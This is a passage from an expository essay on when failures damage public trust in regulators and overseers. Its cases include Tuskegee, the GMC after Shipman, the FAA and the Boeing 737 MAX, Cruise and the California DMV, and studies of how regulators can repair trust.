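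In data from a national household survey, vaccination fell by 23 to 39 per cent in districts with more Islamist support compared with those with less. In an earlier working-paper version of the study, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann estimated a decline of 12 to 20 per cent for each standard deviation of support, a measure of how much districts typically differ.

The result depends on the assumption that vaccination would have followed the same trend in both kinds of district without the revelation. That could be wrong if, for example, violence kept more vaccinators away from areas where Islamist parties were strong. SciTechDaily reports that vaccination fell further among girls than among boys, which suggests that parents' decisions were important, because a shortage of vaccinators would presumably have affected both about equally.

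The method cannot measure any loss of trust that was the same across the country, because the subtraction removes it. If the revelation made every Pakistani parent a little more suspicious, the total damage was larger than the estimate. The study does establish fairly well that an intelligence agency's abuse of trust reduced the use of a sound product, and that the reduction was largest where an organised group had an audience for its account of the abuse.

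### The Tuskegee syphilis study

From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them, even after penicillin became the standard cure. The men did not know the purpose of the study, which ended only after a newspaper exposed it in 1972. The agency responsible for protecting public health had committed the abuse itself, so patients could not turn to it for reassurance.

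Many people have cited Tuskegee as a reason why black Americans distrust doctors, but its effect is hard to measure because black Americans had many other reasons for distrust. In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Alsan and Wanamaker (2016) tried to isolate the effect by combining three comparisons: older black men with other groups, the years before 1972 with the years after, and places close to the study's victims with places further away.

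Suppose, again with invented figures, that near Tuskegee yearly deaths among older black men rose by 3 per 1,000 after the disclosure while deaths in a comparison group fell by 1, so the gap between the groups grew by 4. Far from Tuskegee, deaths among older black men rose by 1 and the comparison group did not change, so the gap grew by 1. The estimated effect is 4 − 1, or 3 extra deaths per 1,000. Subtracting the comparison group's change removes anything that affected all groups in a place, such as the closure of a hospital they all used. Subtracting the change in the gap far from Tuskegee removes national changes in the health of older black men.

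Alsan and Wanamaker found that after the disclosure of the Tuskegee study, older black men became more distrustful of medicine, saw doctors less often and died sooner. They estimated that black men's life expectancy at age 45 fell by up to 1.5 years, which would account for about 35 per cent of the gap with white men in 1980. If this is correct, losing trust in medical authorities shortened the lives of men who had never taken part in the study.

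Kaestner (2024), in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, reassessed the data behind the estimate and concluded that the original analysis used unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, and that it gave no credible evidence of an increase in deaths. Kaestner accepts that the Tuskegee study could plausibly have made black Americans distrust doctors. The dispute is mainly about whether its disclosure in 1972 caused measurable extra deaths.

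Any design that relies on distance from Tuskegee has a weakness, because places near it are in the Deep South, where black people's incomes, work and access to hospitals were changing quickly after legal segregation ended. If those changes affected older black men differently from other groups, and did so differently in Alabama than elsewhere, the three comparisons would not remove their effect, so the mortality finding remains unsettled. The evidence that the disclosure increased distrust is stronger, though it is still correlational.

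### Bristol and Shipman

Two British scandals around 2000 provide a different test, because a regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), was already responsible for protecting patients from bad doctors. The GMC keeps the register of doctors and can strike them off. In the 1990s doctors elected most of its members, so the profession largely regulated itself.

The first scandal concerned heart surgery on babies at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. In 1990 an anaesthetist, Stephen Bolsin, began to raise concerns about the death rate, but operations continued for years. In 1998 the GMC found two surgeons and the hospital's chief executive, who was also a doctor, guilty of serious professional misconduct. A public inquiry led by Ian Kennedy reported in 2001 that between 1991 and 1995, about 30 to 35 more children under one had died after open-heart surgery at Bristol than at a typical unit.

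The Kennedy inquiry described most of the staff as dedicated people working in a badly organised hospital. Nobody was clearly responsible for checking the quality of surgery, and there were no agreed standards for doing so. The GMC did not inspect hospitals or routinely check whether qualified doctors were still competent. Bristol therefore differs from a failed product audit, such as the later case of faulty breast implants, in which a certifier had examined the manufacturer's quality system.

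Harold Shipman was a family doctor near Manchester who killed patients with injections of diamorphine. In January 2000 a jury convicted him of 15 murders, and a public inquiry led by the judge Janet Smith later identified 215 victims. After a court convicted him in 1976 of offences connected with his addiction to the painkiller pethidine, the General Medical Council had sent him a warning letter and let him go on practising without restrictions.

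In her fifth report, published in December 2004, Smith found that the GMC had tended to put doctors' interests ahead of protecting patients, and she doubted that its culture had changed enough. She also criticised the GMC's plan at the time for revalidation, a regular check that every doctor is fit to practise, because the plan would not reliably have identified bad doctors.

The government responded by reducing the profession's control over its regulator. In 2003 a new body began overseeing the GMC and the other health regulators, as the Bristol inquiry had recommended. From 2008 the GMC only had to prove a case against a doctor on the balance of probabilities, instead of beyond reasonable doubt. From 2009 doctors no longer elected any council members, and half the council came from outside the profession. In 2012 a separate tribunal service took over disciplinary hearings, and revalidation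 finally began.

### Trust in British doctors

The polling company Ipsos has asked British adults since 1983 whether they generally trust various professions to tell the truth. Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2020* (2020) reported that 91 per cent trusted doctors to do so, up from 82 per cent in 1983. Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025) reported 85 per cent, down from 88 per cent the year before but still above the 1983 figure.

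The 1983 and 2020 figures make lasting damage to trust in doctors unlikely, though they cannot rule out a temporary fall around 2000. Lasting damage is still possible if trust would otherwise have risen even further, but there was not much room for that. A British reluctance to think badly of respected professions does not explain the result, because trust in the clergy fell from 85 per cent in 1983 to 55 per cent in 2025, and trust in the police fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to 51 per cent in 2025, its lowest level in the series.

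Trust in a profession can fall quickly, as the police figures show, but it is hard to link the fall to one event. A serving officer murdered Sarah Everard, a young woman in London, in March 2021. In the Ipsos survey later that year, trust in the police was 63 per cent, eight points lower than in 2020. But it had already fallen by five points between 2019 and 2020. Ipsos also switched from in-person to telephone interviews in 2020, which can change the answers people give.

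The Ipsos question measures only whether people think doctors tell the truth. That concerns doctors' integrity, whereas Bristol might have made people doubt surgeons' ability. In 2021 Ipsos asked a different question in many countries, about how trustworthy various professions were, and 72 per cent of people in Great Britain rated doctors as trustworthy (World Economic Forum, 2021). This was the highest share of any country, but well below the figures in the yearly British series.

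There is good evidence that the GMC lost authority with the government, which removed doctors' control over its membership. But the Ipsos index covers professions and not their regulators, so it cannot show whether the public also lost trust in the GMC while continuing to trust doctors. Testing that would require survey results for the same question about the GMC from before 1998 and after 2004, and before 1998 most patients had little reason to have an opinion about it. Without such figures, the case that the public lost trust in the GMC depends on what judges and ministers did, and they may have been much more critical of it than the public was.

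### Why distrust spread in some cases

Among the causes of spreading distrust, the evidence is strongest for political use of a scandal, because the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia allows a comparison between the Philippines and other countries. Reñosa and colleagues point out that Brazil, Mexico, El Salvador and Costa Rica had also introduced the vaccine, and none had a comparable outcry. The company's warning was the same everywhere. Some of these countries paused vaccination and resumed it after changing the rules on who should get the vaccine.

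The comparison is imperfect because the Philippine campaign vaccinated more than 830,000 schoolchildren, and a warning frightens more people where more children have been vaccinated. But evidence from Pakistan, which compares districts within one country, supports the same conclusion. In a summary of their work, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021) say that groups that want to sow mistrust can magnify events of this kind. In Britain, by contrast, the main parties had little reason to attack doctors in general. Labour and Conservative supporters still trusted doctors equally in 2025, with 94 per cent of each group trusting them to tell the truth. The figure was 76 per cent among supporters of Reform UK, a newer right-wing party.

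Distrust may also spread further after a breach of integrity than after a failure of competence. Nothing was wrong with the vaccines in Pakistan, and the doctors at Tuskegee knew how to treat syphilis. In both cases people learned that someone might use medicine against them, and no improvement in the product could remove that fear. The Philippine scandal began as a question of competence, about whether the trials had tested for the right danger, and became much more damaging when officials presented it as corruption. This fits Slovic's questionnaire, in which falsified records damaged trust the most.

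Shipman is the obvious exception, because trust in doctors survived even though it is hard to imagine a worse betrayal by a doctor. People probably saw him as one murderer and not as an example of how doctors behave. At Tuskegee, the abuse was a government agency's policy, and many professionals took part in it over 40 years. People seem to consider whether an offender represents the group, which fits Longoni and colleagues' finding that people generalise less from officials than from algorithms. They may generalise about vaccines more as they do about algorithms, because parents have few ways to tell one vaccine from another.

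Personal experience probably also helped maintain trust in British doctors. Most people have their own doctor and can weigh many ordinary appointments against a news story. Parents can't get the same reassurance about vaccines, because they can't observe a disease that their child didn't catch. The Dutch survey of public services also suggested that personal experience matters in this way.

However, patients' experience is a poor guide to whether a doctor or hospital deserves their trust. Many of Shipman's patients thought he was an excellent doctor, and parents at Bristol could not compare the hospital's death rate with those of other hospitals. Most patients never deal with the GMC, so when an inquiry condemns it, they have no good experiences of their own to weigh against the criticism.

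## When does blame for a failure reach the overseer?

A failure counts against an overseer only if a careful overseer would have been less likely to let it happen than a careless one. Even careful overseers miss some faults, so a single failure does not prove that the oversight was poor. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much a reasonable person's confidence in the overseer should fall.

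### What one failure should tell an observer

Suppose Priya thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the regulator of medical software is diligent and a 0.2 probability that it is lax. She expects 2 per cent of the systems that a diligent regulator approves to turn out harmful, and 10 per cent of those that a lax one approves. She then learns that the approved system in her hospital has harmed patients.

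Imagine 1,000 approvals in the proportions she believes. Diligent regulators would have made 800 of them, and 16 of those systems would be harmful. Lax regulators would have made the other 200, and 20 of those would be harmful. Diligent regulators therefore approved 16 of the 36 harmful systems, and Priya's belief that hers is diligent should fall to 16/36. As a formula:

(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10) = 0.016 / 0.036 ≈ 0.44

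Tom starts with the same beliefs but uses none of these systems. He reads in a newspaper that at least one of the 100 systems the regulator has approved has harmed someone. Under a diligent regulator, the chance that all 100 are safe is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.133, so the chance of at least one failure is 0.867. Under a lax regulator a failure is almost certain (0.99997). His belief becomes:

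(0.8 × 0.867) / (0.8 × 0.867 + 0.2 × 0.99997) ≈ 0.78

Tom should hardly change his mind, because a diligent regulator with 100 approvals would probably have had a failure too. Most people who read about a scandal are in Tom's position, and they will blame the regulator too much if they react as Priya did. If Tom learned instead that exactly two of the 100 systems had failed, his belief that the regulator is diligent should rise above 0.99, because a lax regulator would very rarely have so few failures.

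The regulator may also have had no duty to check this kind of software. In that case its diligence makes no difference to the chance of harm, and both Priya and Tom should stay at 0.8.

These results assume that regulators are either diligent or lax, that observers know roughly how often systems fail under each kind, and that systems fail independently, though real failures often share a cause. The calculation also covers only belief in the overseer's diligence, which is one part of trust, and leaves out anger.

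An overseer's visible approval connects it to a failure, which suggests that some blame should reach it. An ignored warning makes the failure much stronger evidence that the overseer was lax, because a diligent one would rarely ignore a warning, as the General Medical Council did when it let Harold Shipman go on practising after a drug conviction. Suppose Priya is 80 per cent confident that a regulator is diligent, and thinks that harm follows a clear warning 1 per cent of the time under a diligent regulator and 10 per cent under a lax one. After such a failure, her confidence falls to 29 per cent. Concealment by the maker makes the failure weaker evidence. If the maker hid the fault so well that a diligent regulator would have missed it 8 per cent of the time and a lax one 10 per cent, her confidence falls only to 76 per cent.

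Closeness to industry mainly affects how much people trust an overseer before a failure. Someone who already suspects that the regulator serves the companies might start with trust at 0.5, and one failure would lower it to 0.17. An overseer that designed the system itself, as Ofqual did, cannot claim that the maker deceived it. If outsiders discover the fault, people have reason to think that the overseer was not looking.

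Real people do not always reason this way. Filipino parents, for example, seem to have blamed schools for the dengue vaccine.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered new software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had approved the model in March 2017.

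The most detailed account of the FAA's role is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, so it gives one party's view, but it draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others. The staff accused the agency of "grossly insufficient oversight" and blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates.

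The FAA delegates much of its checking of Boeing's designs to Boeing employees, called authorised representatives. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure. In 2013, one representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because Boeing feared that calling it new would mean more certification work and pilot training.

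Boeing also kept important test results to itself. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee's investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The law did not require Boeing to share the result. In 2016 the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had just made the software more powerful.

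Concealment excuses the FAA less than it would normally excuse a regulator, because the people who kept quiet were part of the FAA's own oversight system. An overseer that lets a company check itself chooses to depend on the company's honesty, and an observer can reasonably blame it for that choice.

The FAA had even less excuse after the first crash. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A year later its head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of that analysis. The FAA grounded the model three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

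The same design flaw contributed to both crashes, so they should not count as two failures of certification. But the first crash suggests that the FAA approved the plane too easily, while the second suggests that it responded too slowly to a danger it had already estimated.

In a draft survey of FAA employees from 2020, 49 per cent of respondents believed that safety concerns would go unaddressed, and 43 per cent thought that the agency delegated too much certification to industry. Staff also described cases in which managers had overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request.

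### What the public thought of the FAA

The 737 MAX met almost every condition for blaming an overseer, yet the public judged the FAA fairly mildly. YouGov's *A majority (56%) believe that flying these days is “very safe”* reports that, in a poll taken after the grounding, most people thought the agency should have acted sooner. About as many thought it cared more about protecting the industry as thought it cared more about protecting passengers. But 42 per cent said it did a good job of regulating air safety, and only 14 per cent said it did not.

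Opinions of Boeing and its plane were worse. Half of the people in the same poll had an unfavourable or mixed opinion of the company. Twelve years earlier, 61 per cent had viewed it favourably and 6 per cent unfavourably, though that poll did not offer a middle answer. Nine months into the grounding, BofA Securities surveyed 2,135 Americans. Only 20 per cent of those who had heard of the plane thought it was safe and were willing to fly on it, according to CBS News' *Americans who know of Boeing's 737 Max don't want to fly*.

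These figures count against the idea that a failure damages the overseer more than the product. The comparison is rough because the pollsters asked different questions. Approval of the FAA may also have fallen a long way, but we can't tell without a figure from before the crashes.

The verdict was probably mild partly because the FAA oversees all commercial flying, and most of it goes well. The majority who called flying very safe had plenty of evidence, including their own uneventful trips. Ordinary appointments probably protected trust in British doctors in the same way. Despite the conspicuous crashes, passengers could see that the regulator's overall record was good, whereas Tom could not see the overall record from his newspaper.

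People could approve of the FAA in general without accepting its word about the MAX. Among those who would not yet fly on the plane, 60 per cent wanted to wait at least six months after regulators had cleared it. Some might be that cautious about any plane with a history of crashes, whoever approved it. Still, the answer suggests that an overseer can keep a good overall reputation while people put much less trust in its approval of one product.

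### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, needed permission from two state agencies to run its driverless taxi service in San Francisco. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued permits for the cars, and the Public Utilities Commission decided whether the company could charge for rides. In August 2023 the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and its rival Waymo do so (Fortune, 2023). Several widely reported incidents soon followed.

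On the evening of 2 October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian on a crossing and knocked the person into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran over the pedestrian before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

The next day Cruise met officials from the DMV and the highway patrol and showed them footage of the accident. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage ended when the taxi first stopped, and the company did not mention the taxi's later movement. The DMV heard about the movement from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. Eleven days later it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. According to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the reasons included that the vehicles were not safe for public use and that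 the company had misrepresented safety information.

Cruise told CNN (2023) that it had not withheld any video and had shared the full recording when it first reported the accident. It later published the findings of a law firm it had hired, which rebuked managers for poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators but found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. The firm concluded that employees had tried to play the full video but had run into technical problems. Fortune (2024) reported that by January 2024 the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were both investigating, and that the company faced a possible fine of $1.5 million over the alleged cover-up.

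The official response was therefore aimed mostly at the company. The Bayesian account would predict this when a company withholds information from a regulator and the regulator acts once it finds out. The DMV suspended the permits three weeks after the accident, whereas the FAA grounded the MAX four and a half months after the first crash. A suspension also shows that a regulator can stop a company, which Slovic's nuclear questionnaire suggests people find reassuring.

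However, the DMV's record was not entirely reassuring, because it learned of the dragging only when another agency mentioned it. Until then, it had relied on what the company chose to show. The FAA had made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. The Public Utilities Commission was arguably more to blame, since it had voted to expand the service less than two months before the accident.

No poll seems to have measured trust in either Californian body before and after the accident, so the case does not show what the public concluded. The case also differs from the MAX in too many ways for a clean comparison. In San Francisco, one pedestrian was seriously hurt, and a human driver had hit that person first, while the MAX crashes killed everyone on board two airliners.

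### Does relying on an algorithm reduce blame?

The FAA relied on Boeing's judgement, and the DMV relied on Cruise's footage. An official who relies on someone else's assessment might hope to pass on some of the blame if it turns out to be wrong. Legal scholars have worried that algorithms make this easier, since a judge can point to a risk score as the reason for a decision.

Researchers tested this worry in 2021 with two samples totaling 2,765 Americans. Participants read about a judge who released a repeat drunk driver on probation, after which the driver killed a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others the judge followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

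Participants blamed the judge more for following an algorithm's recommendation of probation than for deciding on probation alone, by about 9 per cent of the scale. They also blamed the judge about 6 per cent more for releasing the driver against the algorithm's advice. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect. In a third sample of 1,423 people, surveyed in 2022, the differences were smaller and could have been due to chance. The safe conclusion is that an algorithm's advice does not reduce the blame on the judge, since the evidence that it increases the blame is weak.

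Participants blamed the algorithm when it had given bad advice, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. Evidently, people can blame one party more without blaming another less. If this is true of regulators too, a public that is furious with a company may be just as angry with the agency that approved its product, and evidence of the company's guilt may not help the agency.

The third sample's results may also help explain why advice gave the judge no protection from blame. Many participants thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgement, and this view statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the small increase in blame. The researchers warn that this part of the analysis is fragile. If it is right, an overseer that approves a system because the company's own tests looked good could face the same objection, that it should have relied more on its own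 judgement. Nobody has tested this directly, since the participants rated only a judge who used an algorithm and not a body that had certified it.

People also seem willing to look for someone to hold responsible when an algorithm makes a bad decision. *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) compared Americans' reactions to identical decisions about employment and unemployment by algorithms and humans. Participants thought the algorithms were less fair, more prone to error and less transparent. They were slightly more likely to take legal action over an algorithm's decision than over a person's. A claimant cannot sue software, so the claim would have to be against someone who made, used or approved it.

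### Partisanship and existing distrust

The details of an incident may matter less than described above. Many people decide whether to trust an agency based on who runs the government, and they may interpret any failure to fit the opinion they already have.

Confidence in a regulator can fall after an accident for reasons other than blame, as American attitudes to air safety suggest. AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation* (2025) reports that the share of people with at least moderate confidence in federal agencies to keep flying safe fell from 62 to 55 per cent between January 2024 and February 2025. An Army helicopter and a passenger plane had collided near Washington eight days before the second poll began, and Donald Trump, a Republican, had replaced a Democratic president nine days before the collision. The fall came from Democrats, whose confidence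 dropped from 73 to 60 per cent, so it may reflect the change of president rather than blame for the collision.

The collision itself probably made some people think flying was less safe. Independents have no party in office to defend, and the share who thought plane travel was safe fell from about six in ten to about four in ten, while Republicans' views did not change. Fortune (2025) suggests that Trump may have influenced these reactions by blaming the crash on federal diversity programmes and assuring Americans that it was safe to fly. The poll had only 1,112 respondents, so the figures for each group are approximate.

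The party that trusts American institutions more can change without any product failing. Shin (2026) reports in *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks* that early in 2026, 75 per cent of Republicans and 9 per cent of Democrats trusted the presidency. When Barack Obama was president, about 30 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans had high trust in the federal government, but by 2025 Republicans trusted it more. The surveys did not cover regulators, but an agency whose leaders the president appoints could still gain or lose much of one party's trust after an election, regardless of what its inspectors do.

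An experiment on AI in policing found the same influence before anything had gone wrong. For *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 4,198 Americans in late 2021 and early 2022. Each read that the local sheriff's office or the FBI was considering an AI tool, either to predict where crime was likely or to look for misconduct by the agency's own officers.

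Participants trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. Most of the difference came from Republicans, who favoured the sheriff by 0.64 points. Strong Republicans favoured the sheriff by 0.58 points, while strong Democrats trusted the FBI slightly more. On average, people reacted no differently to a tool for monitoring the police than to one for monitoring the public.

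Some participants also read that the agency did not yet have the resources or expertise to use the tool fully, but this had no effect on trust. This is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian account, because an admission of poor preparation should make a reasonable person expect more failures. The participants' response may still have been reasonable. All of them had already read that such tools might be prone to errors, and the agency said it hoped to acquire what it lacked. They were also judging a deployer's plans, and might pay more attention to an overseer's lack of expertise after someone had been hurt.

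People can learn reasonably from a failure and still be influenced by existing distrust. Suppose two people react to the same failure exactly as Bayes' rule requires. The first starts out 95 per cent sure that the regulator is diligent and ends at 79 per cent. The second starts at 50 per cent and ends at 17 per cent. Both have learned from the failure, but most of the final gap between them existed before it. Researchers who surveyed people only after a scandal would find that politics or general distrust explained their opinions, and would miss that the scandal had changed those opinions.

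Partisanship can also change which overseer people blame for a failure. A Republican who believed that the previous government's hiring policies had caused the collision would have no reason to think less of the officials now in charge.

### An EU scandal that stayed in one institution

A Dutch panel survey can separate an incident's effect from existing distrust. It covered a scandal at the European Commission, the EU's executive. On 21 February 2018, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, promoted his close ally Martin Selmayr twice, the second time to secretary-general. Newspapers alleged favouritism, and the EU's ombudsman later ruled that the Commission had broken its own rules on appointments.

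The panel's 2,153 members rated their trust in several institutions in January, and again in March and June. *How political malpractice affects trust in EU institutions* (van Elsas, Brosius and colleagues, 2020) used these answers to estimate how much people with the same earlier trust and similar backgrounds would trust the Commission, on a scale from 1 to 7, depending on how much they knew about the appointment.

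| Knowledge of the appointment | Trust in the Commission, March | Trust in the Commission, June |
|---|---|---|
| Fully aware | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Had heard of it | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Had never heard of it | 3.6 | 3.4 |

People who knew all about the Selmayr affair trusted the Commission less than others did, and the gap remained three months after news coverage peaked. Trust was 0.2 points lower in June than in March in every group, including people who had never heard of Selmayr. Without that last group for comparison, a researcher could have mistaken the general decline for a delayed effect of the scandal.

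The affair had no significant effect on trust in the European Parliament or the Dutch parliament. The European Parliament is the more interesting case because part of its job is to hold the Commission to account, which makes it a kind of overseer. However, it had no say in the appointment, and the Bayesian account predicts little blame for a body that could not have prevented the failure. People who knew little about politics may have distinguished less carefully between the institutions. Among them, those fully aware of the affair also trusted the European Parliament less, but there were only 20 such people and the difference could have been due to chance.

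People were not randomly assigned to hear about Selmayr. Those who followed the story closely were older and more interested in politics, and they may have read other bad news about Brussels in the same weeks. But general bad news about the EU should have lowered trust in its parliament too. The result is fairly good evidence that one incident can damage trust in one institution, and that people do not simply fit every scandal into a general dislike of authority.

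The damage to trust in the European Commission was at most a fifth of a standard deviation, far smaller than the gap between Republicans and Democrats in trust in the presidency. But this was a mild scandal about a staff appointment, and a regulator that had let people die might lose far more trust. The damage also appeared only among people who knew the story well. People who had only heard of the appointment trusted the Commission as much as those who hadn't heard of it. Regulators are usually less familiar to the public than the Commission, and many people who hear that a product has failed may never learn who approved it.

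## Can an overseer regain trust after a failure?

An overseer that has failed can explain itself or change how it works, and researchers call both trust repair. Explanations are easier to study, because an experimenter can show people different replies to the same bad news. A reform takes years to work, and by then so much else has changed that its effect is hard to isolate. The evidence on explanations is therefore more rigorous, though the evidence on reforms is more useful to an overseer trying to regain trust.

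### Replying to bad news

In 2022, Aleksovska and colleagues ran an experiment in Denmark comparing ways a regulator could reply to reports that it had failed. Each participant read stories about two of three regulators. In the food safety story, broccoli with too much pesticide had poisoned people. In the data protection story, hackers had leaked personal data from an unsecured hospital server. In the finance story, a bank's faulty computer system had overcharged customers. Most of the stories presented the regulator as too lax, but some participants read that the financial regulator had been too strict.

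The stories ended in one of six ways. In one version, the regulator declined to comment. In two others, it admitted the problem and added either an excuse (it had too few resources) or a justification (it had worked within acceptable standards). In another two, it accepted responsibility and either apologised or promised that more staff would prevent a repeat. In the control version, nobody had asked the regulator for a comment. Participants rated their trust in the regulator from 1 to 7. The table groups the four replies into two pairs.

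| Story | Nobody asked | Declined to comment | Admitted the problem | Accepted responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food safety, too lax | 3.92 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 4.03 |
| Data protection, too lax | 3.29 | 3.21 | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Finance, too lax | 3.38 | 3.08 | 3.64 | 3.58 |
| Finance, too strict | 3.41 | 3.32 | 3.35 | 3.59 |

Declining to comment produced the lowest trust in every story. When the regulator had been too lax, accepting responsibility led to about half a point more trust than declining to comment, a statistically significant difference in all three sectors. Admitting the problem without accepting responsibility did significantly better than declining to comment only in finance. Accepting responsibility never did significantly better than just admitting the problem, though the researchers had expected it to work best because earlier research on crises treats blame as the main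 thing people want settled.

Of the four individual replies, the justification and the promise worked best. The justification led to significantly more trust than silence in food safety and finance, and the promise did so in data protection and finance. Neither the excuse nor the apology led to significantly more trust than silence in any sector.

When a regulator answers a journalist's questions, much of the benefit may come from avoiding the further damage a refusal would do, rather than from repairing the original damage. Data protection was the only area in which either pair of replies produced significantly more trust than the version in which nobody had asked.

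None of the replies made a significant difference when the regulator had been too strict. Aleksovska and colleagues suggest that regulators accused of strictness should spend less effort on public statements and more on reviewing their rules. The evidence for this advice is weak. Accepting responsibility scored 0.50 points higher than silence in the finance story with a lax regulator, and 0.27 points higher in the one with a strict regulator. With groups of this size, that 0.23-point difference could easily be due to chance, so replies may help in both cases.

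The experiment does not show how much the failures reduced trust, because every participant read about a failure and nobody rated the regulators beforehand. Average trust was a little below the middle of the scale and lower than other surveys had found for Danish regulators, which suggests that trust fell. Participants also gave their ratings straight after reading. They might judge a promise of more staff very differently a year later if the regulator had not hired anyone.

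### A real mistake by a Dutch regulator

A Dutch study measured trust before and after a real failure. The Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), the Dutch financial regulator, had told banks to review complicated interest-rate contracts they had sold to businesses and to compensate customers. The banks made serious mistakes, the AFM failed to supervise them closely enough, and the customers were not compensated. In June 2016 the AFM published an outside report that harshly criticised its work.

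Grimmelikhuijsen, De Vries and Zijlstra (2018), in *Breaking bad news without breaking trust*, knew the publication date in advance, so they surveyed 819 people five days before it and 564 of them again two days after it. Before the second survey, some participants read the AFM's press release, which apologised and described improvements. Others read one of three critical news articles, and a control group read nothing.

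Belief in the AFM's competence, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell by about 0.5 points among people who read an article and by 0.26 among those who read the press release. It also fell by 0.22 in the control group, because more than half of that group had already seen the news on their own. The drop was 0.36 points among control participants who had seen the news and 0.07 among those who hadn't. Neither the articles nor the press release significantly reduced belief in the AFM's benevolence or integrity.

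Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues conclude that an agency can announce its own failure without losing trust. In their study, people who read the agency's press release trusted it no less than people who read nothing. But nobody was assigned to read both the press release and a negative article, so the study doesn't show whether a press release can undo the harm of such an article. It also can't separate the effect of the apology from the effect of the timing, since the AFM told the story before journalists could.

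The setting was favourable to the regulator. The failure was technical and caused no visible harm to the general public. The participants belonged to the AFM's own consumer panel, which was 81 per cent male with an average age of 61, and one of the three authors worked for the AFM. The researchers point out that a hospital inspectorate whose mistake had killed patients would probably get a much worse reception.

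The Dutch and Danish results suggest a limit to how much trust a regulator's reply can restore. News of the AFM's mistake damaged belief in its competence. In the Danish food safety and data protection stories, the choice of reply affected only beliefs about the regulator's benevolence and integrity. A good reply might therefore convince people that a regulator means well without convincing them that it can do the job. In the Danish finance story, however, the reply also affected beliefs about competence.

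### Does openness raise trust?

Regulators can also explain their decisions routinely, before anything goes wrong. In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues gave 1,546 people different amounts of information about a regulator's choice between punishing an organisation and giving it some leeway. The study covered three agencies, which supervised financial markets, education and health care, and the information raised trust in only two of them. Explaining the reasons for the decision had a larger effect than general openness.

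Publishing information about the companies a regulator supervises has a similarly modest effect. Grimmelikhuijsen, De Vries and Bouwman (2023), in *Regulators as guardians of trust*, tested 12 versions of such disclosures on 5,303 people and found a small gain in trust in the regulated sector, which depended on the circumstances. Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020), in *Latent transparency and trust in government*, report two experiments whose results contradicted their expectations, and argue that the popular belief that transparency is beneficial should be examined more critically.

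These experiments tested the effect of a single act of openness. An agency that holds public meetings for years might gain more trust, because journalists and campaigners could check its claims and tell everyone else what they found. Researchers can test this only by studying the history of real agencies.

### Britain after mad cow disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. In the 1980s it spread through British herds in feed made from animal remains. The agriculture ministry was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety, and for years the government assured people that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in humans.

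An official inquiry into BSE, led by Lord Phillips, found that the government had not lied. It had sincerely thought the risk to people was remote, and it was afraid of causing a panic. But the inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. When the truth came out, the public "felt that they had been betrayed", according to the inquiry's summary in Hansard (2000), the record of parliament. The inquiry also found that BSE had damaged public confidence in official statements about risk.

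The government opened the Food Standards Agency (FSA) in April 2000, partly to restore that confidence. The agency answered to parliament through health ministers and had no duty to promote farming. According to the National Audit Office's *Improving Service Delivery* (2003), it could publish advice without political agreement. It also had a legal duty to make its decisions, and the information behind them, available to the public.

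The agency's board decided food policy in public from the start. Krebs, the agency's first chair, wrote at the end of his term that 50 to 100 people usually came to watch, and that 1,800 more followed his last meeting online (Krebs 2005). The agency also promised to admit what it didn't know, such as whether BSE had infected sheep. Krebs contrasts this approach with the older habit of "decide, announce and defend".

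Four sets of surveys give some idea of what the public made of it.

| Survey | What people said about the FSA | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer attitudes survey, 2000 to 2002 | Confident in its role in food safety | 50% | 60% |
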